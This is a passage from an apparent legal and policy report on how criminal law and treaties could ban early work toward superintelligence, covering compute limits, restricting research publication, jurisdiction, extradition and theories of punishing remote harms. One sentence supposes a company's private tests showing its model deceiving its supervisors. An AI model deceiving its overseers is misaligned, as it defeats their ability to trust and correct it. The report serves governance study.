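| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 | 7.6 months |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^25 | About 3,100 | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^23 | About 100 | 6.3 years |

After ten halvings, a run within the limit could match one that now uses a thousand times the permitted compute. To keep up, officials would have to lower the limit to about 10^21 operations, the size of one of the company's scaling experiments.

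Progress can also come in jumps. The draft's commentary cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

These figures may overstate the danger. They assume that the savings from successive discoveries multiply, but two methods may save some of the same computing. The historical rate also comes from years when researchers published freely and had rapidly growing budgets. But a ban on large training runs that allowed research to continue would still weaken every year, and publication would speed this up by giving each discovery to everyone.

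A research ban would be hard to enforce. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), who helped draft the agreement, called verification one of the plan's weak points. The draft's commentary estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview, but says that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers could escape notice. It suggests starting with funding and publication. Publication is the easiest part to police because it is public, but that also makes journals and conferences among the best ways for officials to learn what researchers can do.

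### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 a small American magazine, *The Progressive*, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked officials there to check the technical details. They replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, ordered *The Progressive* not to publish the secret parts of Morland's article. He accepted that Morland had used public sources and that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But he found that the article brought together key concepts that were not publicly available, and that it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a bomb sooner. The defendants said other countries would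 eventually build the bomb anyway. Warren answered that time can matter a great deal when the weapon is so destructive.

He relied mainly on the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it might result in nuclear war. He also distinguished the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Those documents described past events, and no specific statute prohibited their publication.

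Warren had offered to let five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two media representatives, try to settle the dispute first. The offer failed, and he issued the injunction the same day.

The defendants later asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction, arguing that the three key concepts were already public. Then another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government gave up, and the article appeared in November, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Morland's editors had planned to run it in the May issue, so the injunction delayed it by about six months.

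Supporters of a research ban could use Warren's reasoning about risk almost unchanged, but they would have difficulty finding comparable evidence. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb, told Warren that the article described the essential design of a working weapon. No expert could say the same of the stage 4 algorithm, because nobody knows the design of a superintelligence.

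The injunction was a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a system for classifying AI research would face the same presumption. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, and Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks are enough.

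### Information that is secret from birth

Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which covers Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that Mascheroni admitted passing on. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists unless the government declassifies it. A bomb design that a physicist works out alone at home is therefore already secret. Disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign country carries up to ten years in prison, and disclosing it with intent to do either can carry a life sentence.

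Because the government dropped the Progressive case, no appeals court decided whether this system is constitutional. Prosecutions are also rare. Mark and Scher point out that a trial over leaked secrets can reveal more of them, so officials often prefer to discipline the leaker.

The system would be much harder to set up for AI than it was to create in 1946. The American government then employed or supervised most of the people who understood the bomb, whereas AI researchers work for companies and universities all over the world. Officials would also have trouble telling them what was forbidden, because naming the stage 4 algorithm would show readers where to look, and anything vaguer would not give them fair notice.

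The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 avoids some of these problems because officials notify each inventor individually. If disclosing an invention in a patent application could harm national security, the government can order the inventor to keep it secret, and the inventor can claim compensation. According to the MIRI draft's commentary, officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. But the Act covers only inventions in patent applications, so it doesn't apply to a company that posts its algorithm online without applying for a patent.

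### Source code and weights as speech

A research paper is plainly speech. Code is less clear, because it both explains an idea to people and makes a machine do something.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classed encryption software with weapons and told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. It did not extend the ruling to object code, the version meant only for machines. The court later withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, but never reheard it after the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption code for his students. The Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should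 consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

A recent case about guns makes protection less certain. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes a 2018 New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give code for 3D-printing a gun to anyone except a licensed manufacturer. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit rejected the company Defense Distributed's challenge to the law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that code can be protected speech but found the company had not shown that its own code was expressive. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates needs to meet any further test.

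Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, but not model weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, but they don't use weights, which can be a trillion numbers, to explain ideas to each other. Weights also resemble object code, which the Ninth Circuit left out of its ruling.

Code can be regulated even when the First Amendment protects it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. The government could make the same argument about a program that trains models. The argument is weaker for a paper, which is dangerous only if people read it and understand the idea, because the First Amendment protects communicating ideas.

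### Instructions for committing a crime

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish the advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The stage 4 paper would clearly be protected under this test, because it does not urge anyone to break the law and a reader would need months to use it.

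However, courts do not always apply this test to detailed instructions. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A man had followed many of its instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland. For the purposes of the motion, the publisher accepted that it had intended criminals to use the book. The Fourth Circuit let the victims' families sue, and the publisher later settled. The families would have had a much harder case without that unusual concession.

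Congress used a similar idea in section 842(p) of title 18, passed in 1999. A person can go to prison for up to 20 years for teaching or distributing information about making a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction. The law applies only if the person intends somebody to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or gives it to a particular person knowing that the recipient intends to use it that way.

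This would be a good model for a ban on superintelligence. The founders would be guilty if they posted the algorithm so that someone somewhere would build a superintelligence. A researcher who sent them the algorithm after reading their plan would also be guilty. An ordinary academic would not be guilty of a crime for publishing it, even knowing that some reader might misuse it.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) supports a stricter rule for private help. An American group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organisations how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid this, because even harmless training can free up resources for violence. As Mark and Scher note, the government did not have to prove that either organisation was about to attack the United States. By analogy, Congress could designate illegal superintelligence projects and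 forbid anyone to give them technical help, including safety advice, though secret projects would escape designation. But the court stressed that the law did not restrict independent speech, so the decision gives little support for banning publication to the general public.

### Article 10 and section 58 in Britain

British law gives Parliament more room to restrict publication. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including scientific publication, but allows restrictions that the law sets out clearly and that are necessary and proportionate for aims such as national security. Judges must interpret statutes compatibly with the Convention where possible. Otherwise, they may declare a statute incompatible but cannot strike it down.

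Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information "likely to be useful" to a terrorist, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. A person with a reasonable excuse, which includes journalism and academic research, has a defence. The prosecution does not have to prove a terrorist purpose. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, such as a bomb-making manual, which excludes everyday information even if a terrorist would find it useful.

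That limit would be of little use in a ban on superintelligence, because information useful for building a superintelligence looks like any other computer science, whereas a bomb manual is suspicious in itself. A version of section 58 for AI would either cover every machine learning textbook or leave judges to guess which ones call for an explanation. Exempting academic research would also exempt much of the work that the law was meant to stop.

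### Four ways to share the work

A statute that banned "publishing superintelligence research" would treat very different acts alike. The table compares four things the company, or someone working there, might do. The savings are for a rival planning a run as large as the company's main one.

| Act | What the rival saves | Protection in American courts | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a general theory of why training could be cheaper | Unknown, since the rival must still make it work | Very strong | Leave it lawful |
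| Publishing the full recipe for the stage 4 algorithm | 5 × 10^26 operations | Strong for the text, unsettled for the code | Review first; a serious crime only with intent |
| Releasing the pilot model's weights | At most 3 × 10^24 operations | Probably weak | Require permission; punish knowing release of a banned system |
| Sending the recipe privately to a known violator | 5 × 10^26 operations | Weak | Make it a serious crime |

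The recipe saves the rival more than 160 times as much computing as the weights do, but American courts are more likely to protect the recipe. If a legislator restricted only the weights because that restriction would be easier to defend in court, the rival could still get the larger saving from the recipe.

Weights are dangerous for a different reason. If the pilot model can break into computer networks, anyone who downloads its weights gets that ability at once, without needing to understand how the model works. The release is also permanent, because the company cannot delete other people's copies.

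A private transfer is the easiest of the four to punish fairly. The sender knows who will use the recipe and why, and the public loses nothing if the message is never sent. Clause 7 of ControlAI's draft would make the transfer an offence, but it would apply equally to a professor who publishes the same recipe in a journal.

### Lost safety research and rediscovery

Some of the best safety research would be hard to separate from the research that a ban restricts. Researchers concerned about safety helped to develop training on human feedback, which makes models better at following instructions and also helped to turn them into popular commercial products. A strict censor might have suppressed that research. Outside scientists also need to know how companies train their models in order to find mistakes in the companies' safety claims.

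The MIRI draft's commentary accepts that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and says the limits should be as narrow as possible. Its drafters would still restrict some research, because they think stopping dangerous systems matters more than studying them a little faster. Someone who expects safety research to succeed within a few years will oppose the limits.

Another objection is that secrecy only delays discovery. If one team can find the stage 4 algorithm, another probably will. Judge Warren himself mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a magazine photograph.

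But delay can be valuable, and rediscovery is not always quick. Mark and Scher describe how physicists in America began withholding nuclear research in 1940. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. The physicists in America kept quiet voluntarily, during a war and in a small field. The MIRI draft estimates that roughly 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and secrecy would be much harder to maintain among them.

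A person who independently rediscovers a restricted method should not be guilty just for finding it. The draft agreement would have governments set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. A criminal statute should protect anyone who reports a discovery that way, and punish later disclosure only if the person knew the method was restricted.

### Review before publication

Officials could review the riskiest papers before publication instead of prosecuting authors afterwards. By 2011, two teams of scientists had made a strain of bird flu that could spread between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to leave out important details, then supported publication after seeing revised versions. The review delayed the papers by months, but both appeared in 2012, and the scientists did not have to guess whether they would be imprisoned for publishing.

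A compulsory version for AI could apply only to detailed recipes that greatly reduce the cost of training general-purpose models. The researcher would submit the paper, and the reviewers would have perhaps 30 days to approve it, ask for cuts or seek a court order. If they missed the deadline, the researcher could publish. Skipping the review would be a minor offence, and knowingly defying a court order a more serious one.

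In the United States, however, compulsory review is a prior restraint, so it may be harder to defend in court than punishing researchers after publication, even though it is easier on them. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that American courts expect from a licensing system that affects speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. These safeguards would help, but courts have accepted such systems for things like film screenings and parades, and might not accept one for scientific ideas. Congress could start with voluntary review and offer protection from prosecution to authors who follow the reviewers' advice.

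The reviewers would also need good security, because their files would hold the most useful unpublished methods in the field. A thief could find them there without searching thousands of papers.

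## Writing treaty duties and applying the offence across borders

If Britain alone banned superintelligence, the example company could have its chips delivered to another country and do the training there. Governments could respond by agreeing a treaty under which every member punishes the same conduct. Each government could also extend its own ban to work done abroad.

### Treaties that make states punish early work

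A treaty binds governments, so police cannot arrest anyone for breaking it until their government passes a law to carry it out. Weapons treaties differ in how clearly they require such a law.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) is the most explicit about early conduct. It binds every state, including those outside the weapons treaties. Under paragraph 2, states must forbid any non-state actor to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Their laws must also cover attempts, participation as an accomplice, assistance and financing. The resolution does not mention conspiracy, perhaps because many legal systems have no general conspiracy offence.

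| Text | Early conduct | Help | What states must do | Nationals abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540, paragraph 2 | Developing; attempts | Accomplices, assistance, finance | Adopt "appropriate effective laws" | Not mentioned |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Articles I and VII | Developing | Assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone | Enact "penal legislation" | Covered |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Developing | Not in this article | Take "any necessary measures" | Not mentioned |
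| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Articles 1 and 5 | Developing | Assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone | Take measures including "penal sanctions" | Covered if under the state's jurisdiction |

The three treaties do not mention attempt. They use the word "develop" and leave each government to decide when development begins, which is the problem with a one-sentence ban. A treaty on superintelligence would work better if it combined the resolution's list of early conduct with the Chemical Weapons Convention's requirement that criminal laws cover a country's citizens abroad.

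Resolution 1540 mainly affects non-state actors, meaning people and organisations acting without a state's lawful authority, according to the London policy institute Chatham House. This limit would matter more for AI. A similar resolution on superintelligence would cover the example company but not a laboratory working for a government. It would also fail if the United States or China vetoed it.

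### How far states have complied

By 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported on how they were carrying out Resolution 1540, according to the Security Council committee that monitors it (1540 Committee, 2025). This figure overstates implementation, because a report can describe steps that a government only intends to take. That year, 21 years after the resolution passed, the committee's chair told the Council that full implementation "remains a long-term task", the United Nations reported.

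The more recent figures cover administration rather than law. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, counted 157 states that had named an official contact point and said a full review was due in 2027. The committee's expert group had six of its intended nine members in March 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026).

The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes a stronger legal duty and has an organisation with its own inspectors, but its implementation is also incomplete. Around 2020, the organisation found that about 120 of its 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures it checks for, while roughly 35 had reported none.

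Gaps like these may be tolerable for chemical weapons, because a country without a proper law usually has no one trying to make them. But a superintelligence developer could choose a country because it had no such law, and would need only one with enough electricity for 100,000 chips.

### Limits and inspections in the MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a treaty led by the United States and China. It sorts training runs by size:

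- Runs above 10^24 operations are prohibited.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who must first see the code and data. They may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Runs below 10^22 need no approval.
- Further training of models that already exist is prohibited above 10^23. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the main limit, and anyone could download some of them.

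The company's pilot and main run would both be illegal. Each scaling experiment is small enough to need no approval on its own. But the draft counts a large search for the best training settings as a training run. If officials treated the 40 experiments as one search, that search would total 4 × 10^22 and need approval.

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. The draft would therefore require governments to declare every site with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That many chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. The company's chips are about as fast as H100s, so it has more than 6,000 times the computing power allowed at an undeclared site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register existing sites, which is as long as the company needs for its main run.

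In a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher said small sites would be much harder to find than big ones. But Scher guessed that about three factories make the main component of new AI chips, so inspectors could track those chips from the start.

A government that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection. If the executive council approves the request, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Approval requires consensus, and the council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory and leave the other relying on spies and whistle-blowers.

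### What the MIRI draft asks of criminal law

The draft treaty's provisions on crimes are less precise than those on chips. Article IV requires each government to "ban and prohibit" oversized training runs. Article IX requires deterrent penalties, and new statutes where necessary, but only for the restricted research. A government could therefore argue that shutting down illegal runs and fining the companies fulfils its duty on training. The drafters could close this gap by extending Article IX to training and adding attempt, assistance and finance.

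Legislators should also be careful about copying treaty language into a criminal statute. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, it adopted the treaty's very broad definition of a chemical weapon. Prosecutors used the statute against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the door handle of her husband's lover, burning the woman's thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover such a local crime. The MIRI draft's commentary concedes that the draft's definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers.

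Another provision, in Article II, would be worse in a criminal court. It says that unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This is sensible between governments, because inspectors can count operations more easily than they can establish a developer's intent. In a trial, it would treat the chief executive who wants an office assistant as if he or she wanted a superintelligence. The Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume intent, so an American statute could not safely include the rule.

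### Proposals to negotiate a treaty

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents its text as an example of such an agreement, and the full paper acknowledges that the political will for one does not yet exist. The British and American bills would start negotiations. Clause 32 of ControlAI's draft would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, and clause 33 would require a ministerial meeting at least every six months. A court could check whether the meetings took place but could not make other governments agree to anything.

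Clause 32 also lists what the treaty should contain, including inspections and ways to induce other countries to join. The list omits any duty to create criminal offences or extradite suspects, but Parliament could add both in a line. Sanders and Casar's US bill is more general. It would commit the United States to pursuing international agreements, coordinating with allies and using export controls.

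Governments might instead agree on a looser framework for managing AI risks. It could help with inspections, though it need not ban anything.

### Grounds for prosecuting conduct abroad

Without a treaty, prosecutors depend on their own country's law. International law lets a state apply its criminal law only if the state has a recognised connection with the person or the conduct.

Territory is the most widely accepted basis for criminal jurisdiction. A state can punish crimes committed within its borders, including those that begin abroad and finish there. Many states also claim jurisdiction over their nationals wherever they are, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires.

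Some states, notably the United States, also prosecute foreign conduct because of its effects at home. An attempt has usually had no effects yet, but American courts have accepted intended effects as enough for jurisdiction in cases about plans to smuggle drugs into the country. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligent system built anywhere could kill people everywhere, every country could claim the right to prosecute every developer. People convinced of the danger might welcome that, but a government could also use this power to arrest a rival country's engineers while they changed planes on its territory. Governments that doubted the danger would regard such arrests as hostage-taking.

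Universal jurisdiction lets any state try a few crimes, such as piracy and torture, because they are so widely condemned. A footnote in the MIRI draft suggests that governments might explore extending crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately seek to build a superintelligence. At present those crimes involve an attack on a civilian population, and a training run is not such an attack. The International Criminal Court would be of limited help because neither the United States nor China is a member.

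### Splitting the company between countries

Suppose the UK bill is in force and no other country has a ban. The founders work in London, their 100,000 chips are in a Gulf state, and an investor in New York has supplied $2 billion. At stage 7, the AI agents run in data centres in Norway, Brazil and Malaysia.

Under clause 38 of ControlAI's draft, an offence requires activities carried out in the United Kingdom. That condition is met if a "substantial part" of the "technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" takes place there. The founders choose the goals, hire the researchers and approve each run from London, so most of the organisational steps take place in the United Kingdom. Their lawyers would reply that all 10^27 computing operations happen in the Gulf. The word "or" favours the prosecution, because it suggests that a substantial part of one kind of step is enough.

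English courts already take a similar approach. In *R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010), two men in England published racist material on a website whose server was in California. They argued that the crime had happened in California. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions because a substantial measure of their activities had taken place in England.

Clause 38(2) extends the offence to a person who directs, controls or materially influences "the carrying out of those activities in the United Kingdom". On the most natural reading, it covers somebody abroad who directs work in Britain. The investor could be guilty without leaving New York if her money gave her real influence over a project run from London, and the court may consider funding decisions when it judges influence. But the phrase could also describe directing work from Britain, wherever the work happens, which would settle the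 founders' case. The draft should cover both situations explicitly.

The founders could easily avoid committing an offence under the bill, even as British citizens, by moving to the Gulf before signing their paper and keeping the whole project abroad. Under clause 38(4), nobody commits an offence solely through activities "carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". Britain's ban on nuclear weapons is stricter, because section 47 of the 2001 Act also covers British citizens and companies overseas.

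Copying that rule for every offence in the bill would go too far. A British engineer with a lawful job automating AI research in California could face a life sentence on her next visit home. Parliament could instead apply the ban to citizens abroad only if they intend to develop a superintelligence.

In the case of the agents, each data centre does about a third of the computing, so three governments could each call their share substantial and prosecute, or each could wait for the others. Software might also move the work every hour to wherever electricity was cheapest, and the founders might not know which country it was in. The MIRI draft's commentary considers a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, and makes each government responsible for preventing its part. This covers every part of the activity but does not decide which country holds the trial.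 A treaty could require the countries with the machines to switch them off and preserve the evidence, and give the country where the founders work the first right to prosecute.

### Conspiracies formed abroad

Somchai Liangsiriprasert agreed in Thailand to supply heroin for import into the United States. One of the people he dealt with was an undercover American agent. He could not have been extradited from Thailand, so the agent persuaded him to travel to Hong Kong, then a British colony, to collect his money. The police arrested him there, and the United States requested his extradition. He objected that a Hong Kong court could not have tried the equivalent case of a plot made abroad to bring drugs into Hong Kong unless somebody had taken a step in Hong Kong to carry it out.

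In *Liangsiriprasert v Government of the United States* (1990), the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Hong Kong, held that English courts could try a conspiracy formed abroad to commit a crime in England. Lord Griffiths found "nothing in precedent, comity or good sense" to stop them, and reasoned that the police should not have to wait for smuggled drugs to arrive. The Court of Appeal soon applied the same rule to conspiracies under the Criminal Law Act 1977.

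If the founders agreed in the Gulf to build a superintelligence in Britain, they could therefore be guilty of conspiracy before any of them arrived. Clause 38 would probably not protect them, because it limits offences "under this Act", and conspiracy is an offence under the 1977 Act.

Prosecutors cannot rely on *Liangsiriprasert* if the founders plan to do everything in the Gulf, because the founders do not intend to commit a crime in England, even if their work endangers people there. Section 1A of the 1977 Act covers agreements made in England about conduct abroad, but only if the planned conduct is also a crime in the country where it will happen. If the founders signed in London but arranged for all the later work to take place in a Gulf state with no ban, they could escape liability under section 1A. Prosecutors would then have to argue that the work in London was substantial enough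 to make the venture a British project under clause 38.

### Why extradition fails when only one country has a ban

Countries normally extradite a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both places, a rule called double criminality. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU computer worm spread from the Philippines to millions of computers worldwide. Investigators quickly identified a student in Manila, Onel de Guzman. Releasing a worm was not then a crime under Philippine law, so prosecutors dropped the case and the United States could not extradite him.

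Passing a law later does not solve the problem for earlier conduct. The United States accused Ian Norris, a British executive, of fixing prices between 1989 and 2000. Price-fixing did not become a crime in itself in Britain until 2003, and in 2008 the House of Lords refused to let him be extradited for it. (The Americans later obtained his extradition for obstructing their investigation.)

Britain would have the same difficulty with the New York investor if the US bill lapsed. The Gulf state could refuse to hand over the engineers who ran the chips, and it might be one of the many countries that never extradite their own citizens.

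Extradition might fail even between two countries that ban superintelligence if they define it differently. Suppose the United States asked Britain to extradite a researcher in London for developing a system that beats people at most tasks but could not defeat the police or the army. Her work would meet the American definition, but a British court might find that it was no crime in Britain and release her.

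A treaty can remove most of these obstacles with a common definition and a duty to extradite or prosecute. The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (2005) is a better model than Resolution 1540. Its members must punish attempts, accomplices and organisers, and must treat the offences as extraditable. A member that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite him or pass the case to its own prosecutors.

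None of this binds a country that stays outside the treaty. The MIRI draft would cut off the supply of AI chips to such countries. As a last resort, it would allow members to sabotage a project or destroy its hardware by military force.

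## Testing whether punishing early AI work is justified

A legislature can make almost any early step a crime, but that does not make the punishment fair. When the founders sign their paper and raise $5 billion, they have hurt nobody, and any disaster still depends on many later decisions. Philosophers of criminal law have argued for decades about whether the state may punish someone at that point. Most of them had burglars, gun owners and drunk drivers in mind, and some of their arguments apply differently to AI.

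### Harm that depends on later choices

Much of the debate starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (Duff and Marshall, 2015) points out that writers use this name for two ideas. One is that the state may punish conduct that is itself harmful or dangerous. The other is that it may punish conduct if doing so would prevent harm, which covers far more. The second idea could support a ban on selling kitchen knives, since the ban might prevent a few stabbings, even though selling a knife to a cook is not dangerous.

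In a 1996 essay, the legal theorist Andreas von Hirsch described three ways in which harm can be remote from the conduct that a law forbids:

- The conduct is usually dangerous, but this instance may not be. An example is driving over the alcohol limit, and a ban on training runs above 10^25 operations would work in the same way.
- The harm happens only if somebody later chooses to cause it, as when a thief takes a gun from a parked car. Selling chips and publishing an algorithm are similar.
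- The harm happens only if many people contribute to it, as when a whole town throws its rubbish in the river. Thousands of papers might each make training slightly cheaper.

Von Hirsch thought it could be unfair to hold a person responsible for what others later decide, however bad the result. He and Andrew Simester developed this argument in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011). *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (Ferzan 2013) explains that they treat fair imputation as a matter of principle and do not simply weigh it against the size of the harm. They would punish someone for another person's future crime only if he has a "normative involvement" in it, for example by urging it or giving advice. Supplying a military flamethrower also counts, because the weapon has no lawful core function, but supplying a car does not. AI chips are more like cars, so on this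 view a legislator should require proof that the seller wanted the buyer to commit the crime.

In *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, Dennis Baker similarly objects to punishing people merely for influencing someone else's choice to commit a crime. Andrew Cornford is less sure that the distinction matters so much. In *Indirect Crimes*, he accepts that what other people may do is generally relevant to how we ought to behave, but he worries that we lose the freedom to do valuable things because others fail in their own duties. A professor would have that complaint if she could not teach a course on training models because one student might join the founders.

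A different problem is that any harm may depend on the founders' own later choices. Simester and von Hirsch say that if the state punishes a man for harmless conduct because it may tempt him into crime later, it treats him like a child without self-control. They accept, though, that a criminal intention can make early conduct wrong. Ferzan doubts that this solves the problem, because a man who buys a crowbar for a burglary can still change his mind. She and Larry Alexander would punish a person only after he has created a risk that he can no longer remove simply by deciding to stop.

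Antony Duff also argues, in *Criminal Attempts* (1996), that the law should leave people room to desist. Andrew Ashworth, whom Ferzan quotes, adds that a person may desist through "repentance or failure of courage". At stage 1, the founders have plenty of time to desist for either reason. However, these writers mostly imagine one person deciding what to do next, and one founder's doubts would rarely stop a company. A defence of renunciation also restores some of the opportunity to desist that early punishment removes.

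The argument about later choices is much weaker at stage 6. If a ban's supporters are right, a finished superintelligence could kill people without any human deciding to kill them. Duff and Marshall note that responsibility does not shift so easily to someone who is not responsible for his actions, such as a young child. The same is true of software. If the main run could produce such a system, starting it is more like lighting a fuse than leaving a gun in a car.

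### The case for punishing early

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), the best-known modern defence of the harm principle, offers legislators a way to weigh risks. The state may prohibit conduct at a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is graver, but other people have to accept more risk when the conduct is more valuable. No product, even one as useful as an office assistant, is valuable enough to justify a serious chance of human extinction.

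Supporters of a ban can add that a trial after the disaster may be impossible. This is a good reason for the state to act early, but it does not settle whether it should punish. Ferzan separates punishing a person from stopping him. Someone who intends a crime and acts on that intention can hardly complain if others assume he will commit it and stop him, much as they could in self-defence. Officials who switch off the founders' chips prevent the disaster whether or not anybody goes to prison.

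The supporters' best reply is that officials can stop only the projects they know about, while the threat of prison gives even secret developers a reason to stop. That reply supports long sentences for hiding a project or defying an order to stop more clearly than for signing a paper.

Purely preventive measures can also be harsh. In Tzannetaki and Billis (2020), *Interview with Professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner*, Ashworth says that English law has about 25 kinds of preventive order. Courts make most of them under civil rules, but the penalty for breaking one can be up to five years in prison. He and Zedner call this "under-criminalisation", because the person faces something like a punishment without the protections of a criminal trial.

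Their book *Preventive Justice* (2014) accepts that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but insists that it also owes justice to the people it coerces. They think that the further conduct is from the harm, the weaker the case for punishing it and the more intention matters. Ashworth is also wary of locking people up for what they may do. He told Tzannetaki and Billis that the evidence behind such predictions was not very strong, and he condemned a type of English prison sentence that had kept many offenders detained far longer than their crimes deserved. Courts have records of how often burglars reoffend, but no such records for people who try to build a superintelligence.

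### Why expected harm would convict a bookseller

Suppose the founders' project has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Even if only one project in a hundred gets beyond stage 1, making the chance at the start 0.01 per cent, the expected deaths are still 800,000. By Feinberg's weighing, the state has a very strong case for stopping the founders when they first ask for money.

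Suppose a publisher sells 10,000 copies of a textbook on training large models. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of the readers supplies the missing idea for a secret project, and a 1 in 100 chance that the project then kills all 8 billion people. The chance of disaster from all the copies together is 1 in 100,000. That is 80,000 expected deaths, or eight per copy, so by this measure selling one copy is worse than most murders.

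These probabilities are invented, but more cautious ones do not help much. If the risk from each copy were eight times smaller, at one in 8 billion, every sale would still cause one expected death. Nobody can measure a risk that small, or even tell whether a sale raises or lowers the overall risk. Another reader might discover how to keep AI under control, and if a sale is as likely to save everyone in this way as to kill everyone, its expected harm is zero.

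Developers can use the same kind of calculation to argue against the ban. About 60 million people die each year. If there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay means 3 million more expected deaths, and the same reasoning would seem to justify punishing the legislators who voted for the ban.

A government can still use expected harm to decide how many inspectors to hire, but it is a poor guide to whom a court should punish because it leaves out what the person wanted, what she knew and whether she was responsible for the later events.

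### Four possible limits

Intent is the most obvious way to separate the founders from the bookseller, and it fits both Simester and von Hirsch's theory and *Preventive Justice*. But requiring intent would also exclude from liability the chief executive who wants an office assistant and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of creating a superintelligence. If she is right about the odds, she is imposing a risk on everyone else without their consent, and her harmless purpose does not reduce that risk.

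The law of attempt has traditionally covered only people who come close to the result. This limit would protect the bookseller and give the founders time to stop, but supporters of a ban have the most reason to reject it, because they fear acting too late.

Special knowledge is a more promising basis for punishing the chief executive. An executive may have seen private tests in which the last model deceived its supervisors, while a bookseller knows nothing unusual about her customers. Ferzan thinks Simester and von Hirsch put too much weight on purpose, and would ask whether the person took an unjustified risk. Under that approach, the executive's knowledge could be enough to justify punishment. The law would also have to require testing, as it would with a duty to act on warnings.

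Breach of a licence is different, and Duff and Marshall explain why it can justify punishment. They start with a driver who knows, perhaps from tests, that she can drive safely above the alcohol limit, and who endangers nobody when she does. The state still has good reason to set a single limit, because many drivers would overestimate themselves if they could choose their own. If the rule serves the common good and its burden is reasonable, she ought to obey it, and breaking it is a wrong that the state may punish, though she is not guilty of endangering anyone.

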